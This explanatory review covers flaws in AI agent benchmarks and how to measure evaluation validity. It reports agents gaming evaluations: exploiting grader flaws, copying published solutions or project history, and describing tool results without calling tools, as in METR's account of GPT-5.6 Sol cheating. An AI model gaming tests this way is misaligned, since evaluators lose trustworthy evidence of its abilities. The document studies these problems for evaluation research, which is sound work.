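In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight prominent agent benchmarks. Their program, designed to score as highly as possible without solving any tasks, scored at or very near 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, as Buntz reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (2026).

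*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, describes an automated auditor called BenchJack. Across ten benchmarks, it achieved near-perfect scores on nine and identified 219 flaws. The researchers sort the flaws into eight classes, most of which involve misplaced trust. The grader may share an environment with the agent, run code the agent supplied, or rely on results the agent could have altered. The agent may also have access to the answers, or more permissions than the task requires. The remaining classes are weak text matching, gaps in the grading rules, and language-model graders that can be swayed by text in a submission.

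BenchJack studies a benchmark's code before it attacks, so it starts with knowledge that an agent under test would usually lack. But its attacks may use only information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run. A perfect score by BenchJack therefore shows that a perfect score can be meaningless in that environment, but not how many published scores are meaningless. Some published scores are at least partly meaningless. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but which had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' own histories.

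The researchers also had BenchJack repeatedly attack and repair four benchmarks without fatal design flaws. The share of tasks it could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. This is good evidence that developers can fix many flaws with little effort, but weaker evidence that the repaired benchmarks are secure, because a different attacker might find exploits that BenchJack missed.

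### From an exposed shortcut to a misleading score

A flaw distorts a particular score only if it affects the credit that the agent receives. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, propose a condition called protocol validity, which holds when the intended capability stays necessary for earning the score. They define the protocol as the whole process that turns a task into a score, and write it as

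P = {E, I, S, V}

- E is the *environment* in which the agent works.
- I is the *information flow*, which determines what the agent can learn during the run.
- S is the *scoring function*, which assigns credit.
- V is the *verification mechanism*, which supplies evidence that the agent earned the credit in a way that fits the claim about its capability.

A scoring program can correctly report that an agent's code passes every test, but evaluators need separate evidence to verify how the agent obtained it.

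Shao and colleagues describe a failure of protocol validity in three steps: the protocol exposes a shortcut, the agent exploits it, and the resulting score misleads people, who take it as evidence of the intended capability. In one task from the AutoLab benchmark, the agent had to discover an efficient procedure for sorting numbers, but the task referred to an optimal solution that was already public. The agent submitted that solution and the grader gave it full marks, although the agent's record showed no search of its own.

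The agent broke no rule here, but Shao and colleagues do not require a broken rule to consider a measurement spoiled. Searching the web or reading a file can spoil it even if the rules allow it. But suspicious behaviour does not always spoil a measurement. If an agent reads a hidden file but does not use it, its score is still valid. If it submits answers copied from the file but gets no credit for them, its score is not inflated. A score can also mislead without any exploit, as when a grader gives full marks to an empty submission.

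The size of the distortion is the Mislead gap:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. If an agent scores 0.9 by copying and would have scored 0.7 unaided, the gap is 0.2, so most of the score was deserved. To calculate the gap, evaluators need a defensible value for S_intended, for example from a rerun with the shortcut removed.

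### The audit of 2,385 runs

Shao and colleagues used the program HackDetect to audit 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. The program searches each record for possible evidence of a shortcut and has a language model judge each piece of evidence. It then checks the judge's citations against the agent's actions, the agent's submitted work and the grader's output.

HackDetect flagged 431 runs, or 18%, but 355 of them came from two benchmarks. It flagged 67.0% of the runs on Frontier Science, a set of research questions, where the agents had mostly found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. It also flagged 66.7% of the runs on AutoLab. On everything else it flagged 76 of 1,855 runs, or about 4%.

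The 67% figure covers only passing runs. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 made 960 attempts and passed 494 times, and HackDetect flagged 331 of those passes, or about 34% of all attempts. If none of the flagged passes counted, the pass rate would fall from 51% to 17%. That rate would be too low if the agents could have worked out some of the answers themselves, and too high if HackDetect missed some of the copying.

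For five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the researchers audited only runs that already looked suspicious. The 21.7% rate they report for SWE-bench Verified is therefore not an estimate of how often agents use shortcuts across all runs on that benchmark.

To measure HackDetect's accuracy, the researchers labelled 53 Frontier Science runs by hand. HackDetect flagged 31 of these runs, and 29 of those had involved copying, giving a precision of 0.94. Copying occurred in 38 runs overall, so its recall was 0.76.

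The precision figure may not apply to other benchmarks, because copying was so common in this sample. HackDetect wrongly flagged two of the 12 honest solutions. At that error rate, only about one flag in five would be correct on a benchmark where 5% of runs involved copying. But HackDetect seems to produce fewer false positives elsewhere. It flagged none of 820 runs in five of the audited sets, and its results matched all 21 human labels on a sample from MLS-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark.

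Any audit of this kind also depends on complete records. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports that another automated auditor flagged 10 of 11 runs that outside auditors had ruled to be cheating. It missed the other run because the relevant script was never recorded.

Only five cases have a measured Mislead gap, with values from 0.447 to 1.00. The largest comes from the empty submission that received full marks. Two come from the developers of another benchmark, EdgeBench, and one from a test that Shao and colleagues constructed to show the problem. The smallest, for Frontier Science, is the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and that of the remaining runs (0.403). Those two groups may have differed in other ways, so scores might fall by a different amount if agents lost access to the papers. The five cases show that a shortcut can account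 for most of a score, but not how much shortcuts inflate agent benchmarks on average.

### Graders that reject correct work

Protocol validity requires only that an agent need the capability to pass, so a grader that failed every submission would satisfy it. Zhu and colleagues also require that a valid test let capable agents pass.

SWE-bench Verified often violated this second requirement, as OpenAI found in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. One set of tests,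 for example, requires a function name that appears nowhere in the description, so many correct solutions fail.

The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model often failed, so it overstates how common such faults are in the whole benchmark. The faulty problems number 82, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the apparent room for improvement therefore came from faults in the test. OpenAI's selection method was also unlikely to find overly lenient tests, since problems with such tests would be easy to pass.

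Some models still passed the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it referred to a later version of the software, which had introduced a feature that the tests required but the problem did not mention. Memory of the real project helped because skill alone was not enough to pass those tests. A grader that rejects correct work can therefore reward memorisation.

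People sometimes confuse the two ways a test can be wrong. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's audit as finding that flawed tests could pass incorrect solutions, but OpenAI mainly found that tests reject correct ones.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken. A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249.

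Some tests were too strict and some task descriptions left out requirements, so correct work failed. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete work passed. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common label was that the tests checked too little, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Some task descriptions also pointed models towards the wrong behaviour.

The best models had passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. The AI-assisted count left 531 tasks not known to be broken, and the engineers' count left 482. At least 56 of the passes by the first count, or 105 by the second, must therefore have been on broken tasks. Some of these may have been incomplete fixes that weak tests let through, lucky guesses or copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that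 ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Undeserved passes and undeserved failures partly cancel out in a total score, so a believable total is little evidence that individual tasks were scored correctly.

Repairing one kind of error can create the other, because developers who hide a file to close a shortcut may also hide something an honest agent needs. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) argues that reading the changed code is not enough to confirm a repair, since the exposed information may still be available by another route. It recommends running agents again to look for new shortcuts and check that the task can still be solved legitimately. The paper examined 3,810 passing runs and found that the share of unearned passes often, though not always, rose from one generation of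 models to the next, which means that a benchmark can become less valid even if nobody changes it.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When evaluators cannot rerun a test without its shortcuts, they have to decide how to count the runs in which an agent used them. METR (2026) faced this decision in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR classifies a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold, and its estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended heavily on how it counted those runs.

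| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The first row uses METR's standard method, which rates the model roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker than Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. The last row would put it far ahead of both.

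Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 60% if they discard those runs, and 80% if they count cheating as success. If cheating had been impossible, the agent might have solved none of those five tasks or all of them, so its success rate could have been from 30% to 80%.

METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent does the job within the rules. This suits a company that would reject any work obtained by cheating. The rule probably underestimates the agent's ability, because the agent might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. A company buying an agent mainly needs to avoid overestimating it, but underestimating it may be the more dangerous mistake for a safety evaluator, so the rule is less cautious when used to evaluate safety.

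If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the agent can pass by any route. That takes skill, but not necessarily the skill the tasks were meant to test. Human working time also becomes a less reliable guide to difficulty, because a shortcut through a 20-hour task may be no harder than one through a 2-hour task. The 270-hour figure is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

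Discarding the runs where the agent cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. That is doubtful if agents cheat most when they are stuck, because the remaining tasks would be the ones they found easier and the estimate would be too high. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

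None of the three figures is the score that Shao and colleagues call S_intended. METR would have to remove the shortcuts and rerun the model to estimate that score. Changing the instructions might also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. But a model that cheats less after a clear warning might still cheat when a user forgets to give one.

METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks. That is a reasonable use of outside evidence, but past trends are a poor way to detect a sudden jump in ability. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

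### What a protected score means

Even a benchmark with no shortcuts and no faulty tests might measure something other than what its name suggests. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, checked that its reference solutions scored 1 and that an agent that did nothing scored 0. The paper notes that these checks show only that the grader and the reference solutions agree. If the developers had misunderstood a rule and built the same mistake into both, every check would still have passed, so they also asked an expert to confirm the labels.

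Evaluators also need to define the capability before they can apply the conditions. Copying a paper's solution is a shortcut on Frontier Science if the benchmark is meant to test independent scientific reasoning. If it were meant to test whether an agent can find answers to research questions, the same runs would be legitimate successes. Shao and colleagues start from the "intended capability", and Zhu and colleagues from the "target capability", but neither condition includes a way to choose it. The checklist does include a reporting step in which developers specify the capability and justify their test of it.

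This objection limits what the conditions can achieve, but they are not redundant. In Kane's terms, they support the scoring inference, on which all the later inferences depend. They also direct evaluators to evidence that latent-ability models and reliability coefficients leave out, such as the files an agent opened and the code that graded its work. The argument-based approach can use this evidence but does not specify which files to check.

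Protecting a score can also make a test less like the job. Zhu and colleagues advise developers to freeze the environment and avoid live websites, which can change and break tasks, as happened in OSWorld. But programmers routinely search the web and reuse existing fixes, and the software company would be happy for its agent to reuse a good one. A test that prevents this gives clearer evidence of unaided skill but weaker evidence of how well the agent would maintain the company's code.

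## Models of how errors combine along the pipeline

An evaluation can have some faulty tasks, an unrealistic simulated user and a grader that makes mistakes at once. Zhu and colleagues' checklist helps evaluators find each of these faults, but it doesn't show them how to work out how much several faults together weaken the final claim. Caban proposed a formula for this.

### Caban's product rule

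Caban divides an agent evaluation into three layers, gives each one a validity between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

V_total ≤ V_1 × V_2 × V_3

V_1, task-generation validity, is one minus the total variation distance between the test's mix of tasks and the ideal mix for the construct. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions. Suppose 50% of real passengers want to change a booking, 30% want to cancel one and 20% want to complain, while a test contains 70% changes, 30% cancellations and no complaints. The differences are 20, 0 and 20 percentage points, so the distance is 0.20 and V_1 is 0.80.

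Nobody can observe the ideal mix, so Caban suggests showing 100 tasks to experts and using the share they accept. That share is a different quantity. In this example, experts might accept every task because each is a realistic request, and V_1 would then be 1 even though the test includes no complaints.

V_2, simulation validity, is the intraclass correlation between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with real users on the same tasks. Caban uses the version that measures absolute agreement:

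ICC = σ²_task / (σ²_task + σ²_source + σ²_residual)

Here σ²_task is the variance between tasks, σ²_source is the variance from any constant gap between simulated and real users, and σ²_residual is the remaining variance. If the agent scored 10 points higher on every task with simulated users, an ordinary correlation would still be perfect, but this correlation would fall. Caban wants evaluators to calculate it separately for each group of users.

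V_3, judgement validity, is the grader's agreement with an independent reference, such as human verdicts, after a correction for chance.

A pipeline that loses 30% of its validity in the first layer, 20% in the second and 25% in the third would keep at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42 of it. Caban advises against using scores for consequential decisions without independent validation if this product is 0.50 or less, and would redesign the pipeline if it is 0.30 or less. Caban motivates the multiplication by arguing that each layer lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, but does not derive the bound from this argument.

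### Agreement corrected for chance

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, supplies a small example of how to calculate agreement. A program and a majority of three people each judged whether an agent had succeeded in 85 runs:

| | People: success | People: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Program: success | 19 | 5 |
| Program: failure | 13 | 48 |

They agreed on 67 of the 85 runs, or 79%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both gave mostly failures. The program passed 28% of the runs and the people passed 38%, so two unrelated graders with those pass rates would agree about 55% of the time. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the graders achieved:

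κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.788 − 0.554) / (1 − 0.554) ≈ 0.53

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The program and the people disagreed on 21.2% of the runs. Alpha compares this with the disagreement expected by chance. Of the 170 pooled verdicts, 56 were successes and 114 were failures, so two drawn at random would differ 44.4% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.212/0.444, or about 0.52.

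The two coefficients are nearly equal here, but alpha works in more situations. Kappa is for two fixed graders who both judge every run. Alpha allows missing verdicts and any number of graders, and on a five-point scale it can count 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5.

Both depend on how often agents succeed, for the same reason that lopsided ratings lowered kappa in Uuk and colleagues' review. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, reports the same effect. A grader that judges 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly has a kappa against the truth of 0.80 if half the runs succeed, but only 0.43 if 5% succeed. V_3 would therefore fall when evaluators tested weaker agents, even if the grader stayed the same.

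### Estimates for four benchmarks

Caban applied the formula to published findings on four benchmarks and gave τ-bench two rows because its simulated users match some groups of people better than others.

| Benchmark | V_1 | V_2 | V_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench "retail", speakers of Standard American English | 0.62 | 0.88 | Undefined |
| τ-bench "retail", speakers of African American Vernacular English | 0.62 | 0.80 | Undefined |
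| OSWorld | 0.72 | 1.00 | Undefined |
| SWE-bench | 0.59 | 1.00 | Undefined |
| WebArena | 0.97 | 1.00 | Not measured |

The τ-bench rows mix two sets of tasks. The 0.62 is one minus the 38% that the silent agent scored on the airline tasks, as Caban acknowledges. The 0.88 and 0.80 come from the retail tasks used in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). Multiplying 0.62 by 0.88 gives 0.55, which describes neither set of tasks.

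The 38% figure is also not a total variation distance, because real passengers, like those in the impossible tasks, ask for things that the rules forbid. The distance from the ideal mix would be 0.38 only if real passengers never made such requests and the other tasks were in the right proportions.

For SWE-bench, Caban calculates a V_1 of 0.59 from the 41% of leaderboard entries that changed after researchers added more test cases. But a few bad tasks can affect many entries. Using the 5.2% of problems whose tests can pass incorrect fixes would raise V_1 to 0.95.

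Most of the V_1 values describe graders. Zhu and colleagues class the OSWorld and SWE-bench faults as failures of outcome validity, and Caban concedes that WebArena's 0.97 comes from loose grading. The V_2 values of 1.00 are generous, because Caban's second layer includes simulated environments as well as simulated users, and a copy of a website can differ from the real one.

Caban gives no total for any of the benchmarks because V_3 is missing. τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench each use a single deterministic rule as the grader, so there is no disagreement between graders to measure. WebArena uses a language model to grade some of its tasks, but Caban found no published comparison of the model's verdicts with human ones.

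For these three benchmarks, V_3 is better described as unmeasured than undefined, though it was right not to invent a number. Agreement among graders is undefined when there is only one grader, but evaluators can still compare a rule's verdicts with people's. Caban cites Gurram's comparison for a text-matching rule, which is also deterministic, and the paper's instructions call for such a study before evaluators calculate a total.

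### Whether validities multiply

Suppose 70 of a test's 100 tasks are sound, the simulated user behaves realistically in 80, and the grader is right in 75. If these faults are independent, the product rule predicts that about 42 tasks will be free of all three.

Faults may also cluster, since a badly written task could confuse both the simulated user and the grader. If all the other faults fall on the 30 badly written tasks, 70 tasks remain sound. If no task has more than one fault, 30 + 20 + 25 = 75 tasks are faulty and 25 remain sound. The true figure can therefore be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.70, and 0.42 is not an upper bound.

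Caban argues that the bound holds even if one company's models generate the tasks, play the user and grade the runs. Shared biases could make each layer worse than studies of other pipelines suggest, so it is sensible to use models from different companies. But if shared biases make the layers fail on the same tasks, more tasks stay sound than the product allows.

The product rule is exact if each stage is a linear function of the one before plus its own independent noise. The correlation between the first and last stages is then the product of the correlations between neighbouring stages. Caban's three quantities are not correlations of that kind.

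They are also different kinds of quantities. V_1 compares proportions of tasks, V_2 is a ratio of variances, and V_3 is a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If both graders pass half the runs, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 75% of them, not that half the verdicts are right. Kappa can also be negative, which would make the total negative.

For τ-bench, Caban replaced the intraclass correlation with one minus the calibration error, which is the average gap between success rates with simulated and real users. These measures can differ widely. Suppose an agent's success rates on four tasks are 45%, 55%, 45% and 55% with real users, and 55%, 45%, 55% and 45% with simulated ones. The average gap is only 10 points, so V_2 is 0.90, but the intraclass correlation is negative because the simulated users reverse which tasks are harder.

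Faults can also interact in ways that no product can represent. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined 34 record-changing tools in four agent benchmarks and confirmed defects in seven. One defect lets an agent "refuel" a suspended phone line. In runs built to isolate this defect, the grader rewarded the refuel every time and failed the agent if the researchers repaired the tool. Under the product rule, repairing one part can never lower the total, but here repairing the tool without also repairing the grader would produce wrong verdicts. Caban's three layers also have no obvious place for a faulty tool.

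### Simulated users and real people

Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to take the simulated user's place in 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. The agent was always GPT-4o. They had first run each task five times with a simulated user, then chosen three tasks at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%. They measured calibration error as

ECE = Σ_i w_i × |h_i − s_i|

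where h_i and s_i are the success rates with human and simulated users at difficulty level i, and w_i is that level's share of the human runs.

The agent succeeded in 50.6% of runs with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The gap in success rates remained statistically significant after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

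The agent's success rate on the same tasks was 50.0% with simulated users and 50.6% with the first group. The errors for that group nearly cancelled out, because simulated users made some tasks look too hard and others too easy. Using simulated users would therefore barely weaken a claim about the agent's average success with these speakers, but it would weaken a claim about which tasks are hard for the agent much more, so the two claims need different values of V_2.

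The calibration errors are probably overestimates. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, which would place the task at the 0% level. The agent would then do better on it in new runs with the same simulated user, but the study would count that improvement as a difference between simulated and real users. When the researchers asked the simulated user to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 changed level.

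Real people also differ from one another. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people complete all 165 τ-bench tasks in three separate groups. Comparing these groups gave a calibration error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, so Caban's substitute for V_2 would be only about 0.92 even if real people played the user. GPT-4o as the simulated user did barely worse, with an error of 0.096.

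But GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for resemblance to human communication style, while people scored 87.4 when compared with one another. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users are too cooperative and make agents succeed more often than they do with real people. Similar success rates therefore do not show that a simulated user behaves realistically.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) found the same problem within single runs. It kept the agent fixed and changed only the simulated user, and the average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. In 24.4% of the runs where the agent succeeded, the simulated user failed a separate check of whether it had played its part faithfully. On telecom tasks, the agent scored 0.947 with each of two simulated users whose faithfulness scores were 0.474 and 0.737.

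Replacing the simulated user with real people also raises the question of whether failures caused by the user should count against the agent. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with real people, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. An airline that wants its passengers' problems solved should count these failures, since real passengers will misunderstand things too. A developer who wants to know whether the agent follows clear instructions may prefer the more obedient simulated user.

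### Graders and people

Caban's evidence on graders comes from an earlier version of Gurram's paper, which reported the 0.049 for the text-matching rule and the agreement of 0.835 between two annotators. In the revised version, the figure for the rule falls to −0.011, and agreement is 0.877 among three annotators. The figure for a panel of three language models falls from 0.432 to 0.413, and the figure for GPT-4o-mini alone falls from 0.567 to 0.536.

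Caban treats agreement between people as an upper limit that automated graders fall short of. Gurram's later work undermines this, because the people were often wrong. The benchmark's references did not include the actual answers. For example, the reference for a weather question might be "Weather analysis for Mumbai", with no temperature, so neither the annotators nor the language models could tell whether the agent had reported the right temperature or had looked it up at all.

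Gurram's remedy was the program in the 85-run example, which recomputes what each tool should have returned and checks the agent's calls and answer against that. The program disagreed with the people on 18 runs. The recomputed results supported the program in 16 of them and the people in none. In eight of the 18, the agent described a plausible result without calling any tool.

Caban's formula would give this program a V_3 of 0.53, a loss of nearly half the validity, even though the program was usually right when it disagreed with the annotators. The count of 16 may overstate how often it was right, since Gurram developed the program while looking at some of the same data and a single person settled the disagreements. Still, the annotators' agreement of 0.877 mainly reflected the incomplete evidence they shared.

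Language-model graders do better in other tests of agents. *EVIDENT* (2026) compared three of them with people on 126 runs by agents that operate graphical interfaces, and the graders' agreement with people (kappa) was between 0.817 and 0.871. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), an automated grader's agreement with the majority of four experts was 0.707 on one measure, while the experts' agreement with one another was 0.398. A grader can match the majority better than the experts match each other because a majority vote can average out individual quirks.

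### Estimating the error instead of bounding it

An evaluator who knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can correct the pass rate directly. Let f be the share of failed runs that the grader wrongly passes, and m the share of successful runs that it wrongly fails. If the true success rate is p, the grader will report

q = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (1 − f − m)

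Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose f is 15% and m is 8%. A reported pass rate of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.77, or about 58%. A reported 30% becomes 19%, and a reported 80% becomes 84%. The same grader therefore overstates the pass rates of weak agents and understates those of strong ones, which a single validity coefficient between 0 and 1 cannot express. When a grader performs at chance level, f and m add up to 1 and the denominator is zero. No correction is possible then, because the verdicts contain no information about success.

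The error rates have to come from a suitable sample. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, compared a language-model grader with people on 278 decisions about individual criteria and found a kappa of 0.75. The grader passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people marked as failed, and failed 16 of the 202 that people marked as passed.

Those last two figures can't safely be used as f and m, because the researchers chose the sample partly by the grader's verdict. Suppose the grader passed 60% of all decisions on the benchmark. Passes would then be overrepresented in the sample, where they make up 71%. It is safer to start from the verdicts. In the sample, 94% of the passes and 20% of the fails deserved a pass, so the true pass rate would be about 0.60 × 0.94 + 0.40 × 0.20, or 64%. Using 12/76 and 16/202 as error rates would give 58%, which wrongly puts the true rate below the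 reported 60%. A full correction would also have to allow for the different types of criteria in the sample.

A scoring rule's error rates can also differ between agents. On the same 306 tasks, Gurram's text-matching rule gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.4% and GPT-4o-mini 52.6%, while the program that checks tool calls gave them 5.6% and 32.7%. Gemini rarely called a tool, but its invented answers often contained the words the rule matched. The same pair of error rates could not correct both scores unless the rule was much worse than guessing for both agents. Evaluators therefore need to check some runs by hand for each agent they compare.

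A corrected score is still uncertain. Metrologists, who study measurement in the physical sciences, handle this with an uncertainty budget. They list every known source of uncertainty, estimate how much each would move the result, and combine the effects. If the sources are independent, the total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squared effects. The method also works for correlated sources, because the calculation then includes their covariances.

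The corrected 58% could have the following error budget. The evaluator ran 200 tasks once each and hand-checked 100 failed and 100 successful runs to estimate f and m. The figure for the simulated user is the spread in GPT-4o's success rate, which ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across the four simulated users that Seshadri and colleagues tried.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard uncertainty (points) | Effect per point | Contribution (points) |
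|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of tasks and runs | 3.5 | 1.30 | 4.5 |
| Rate of wrong passes, f | 3.6 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Rate of wrong fails, m | 2.7 | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Choice of simulated user | 4.0 | 1.30 | 5.2 |
| Combined | | | 7.4 |

The 95% range is roughly 44% to 73%. Hand-checking more runs would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the simulated user and the sample of tasks. An evaluator with money left over should therefore spend it on trying more simulated users or adding tasks. Caban's formula would also identify the weakest layer, but not how many points of the score are in doubt.

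This kind of budget assumes that the simulated users are right on average. If they all make the agent look better than real people would, the evaluator has to estimate that bias from runs with real people and subtract it. The budget also covers only the errors that someone has listed. It requires a definition of success, which the airline test lacked for its impossible tasks.

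## Whether a long trajectory can be measured step by step

An uncertainty budget counts each run as one observation, a pass or a fail, even if the agent took hundreds of steps. Researchers disagree about whether evaluators should score those steps as well.

SWE-bench and τ-bench score only the outcome. The argument for this is that users mostly want the result, and step-by-step grading against an expected route would penalise an agent that reached a good result in a way the test's designers never thought of. The argument for scoring steps is that evaluators learn very little from a single pass or fail after six hours of work, particularly when they can do only a few long runs, and that a pass can hide a step that broke the rules.

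Scoring an agent's steps is different from testing its parts separately. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, argue that many failures come from how planning, memory and tools interact over a whole trajectory, so good components don't guarantee a good run. They classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, published up to March 2026. Only 14 were mainly about how behaviour holds up over time, compared with 105 on behaviour in general.

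### Why steps are not ordinary test items

Suppose three airline agents handle the same request. Agent A cancels the right booking and moves on to the refund. Agent B cancels the wrong booking, so it must next detect and undo the mistake. Agent C stops after one failed search.

Agents A and B now face different problems, so their next steps can't be compared directly. Agent C never reaches the refund, so we can't tell whether it could have handled one. Weak agents leave more of these gaps because they tend to drop out early. Results at step 50 therefore come mostly from strong agents, and step 50 may look easier than step 5 even if it is harder.

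Item response models multiply the probabilities of separate results, which requires local independence. For results X_1 to X_n and ability θ, it means

P(X_1, …, X_n | θ) = P(X_1 | θ) × P(X_2 | θ) × … × P(X_n | θ)

For the steps of a run, the general expression is

P(X_1, …, X_n | θ) = P(X_1 | θ) × P(X_2 | θ, X_1) × … × P(X_n | θ, X_1, …, X_(n−1))

Assuming local independence removes the earlier results from each factor, but Agent B's wrong cancellation affects its next step. An ordinary test also fixes the number of items, n, in advance, whereas the length of a run depends on what the agent does.

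Ordinary benchmarks come much closer to local independence. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) checked this with a statistic called Q3, the correlation between two items' results after subtracting what the fitted model predicts. The average Q3 was 0.004 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and 0.002 on GSM8K. After a standard adjustment, at most 1% of item pairs exceeded 0.20. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that clearing a model's memory between questions does not guarantee local independence, because two questions may still need the same additional skill. The steps of an agent's run also share an environment.

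### What recovery does to the simplest model

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with a deliberately simple model. The agent succeeds at each step with the same probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the run. Its chance of completing t steps is then p^t. With 99% success per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

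If an agent has the same independent chance p of succeeding at each step, its chance of completing a run falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% per step, it has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps can therefore let an agent complete runs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

This calculation fails when an agent can recover from its errors. Suppose the agent still makes an error on 1% of steps, but repairs 90% of its errors before they do lasting harm. Only 0.1% of steps are then fatal, and its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.999^100, or about 90%. An agent that made errors on 0.1% of steps and repaired none would have the same chance of finishing, but step-by-step scoring would find a tenth as many errors.

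Agents sometimes recover in most of the runs where they make an error. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, recorded when an agent first made a tool call that the environment could not carry out, for example because it referred to a nonexistent record. In one condition, the language model Llama 4 Maverick attempted 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls. It made an invalid call in 190 runs and still succeeded in 138 of them. The other ten runs all succeeded. If every invalid call had made its run fail, the success rate would have been 5%, but it was 74%.

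### Whether the failure rate stays constant

The simple model also assumes that an agent is as likely to fail at the end of a run as at the beginning. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents in METR's tests have a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need for the task. Each agent would have a half-life, and doubling a task's length would square its chance of success. An agent's 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, gives ratios between a quarter and a sixth across models.

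Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from mistakes. That inference is weak because an agent that makes frequent errors but repairs most of them can have the same constant hazard as one that makes rare errors and never repairs them.

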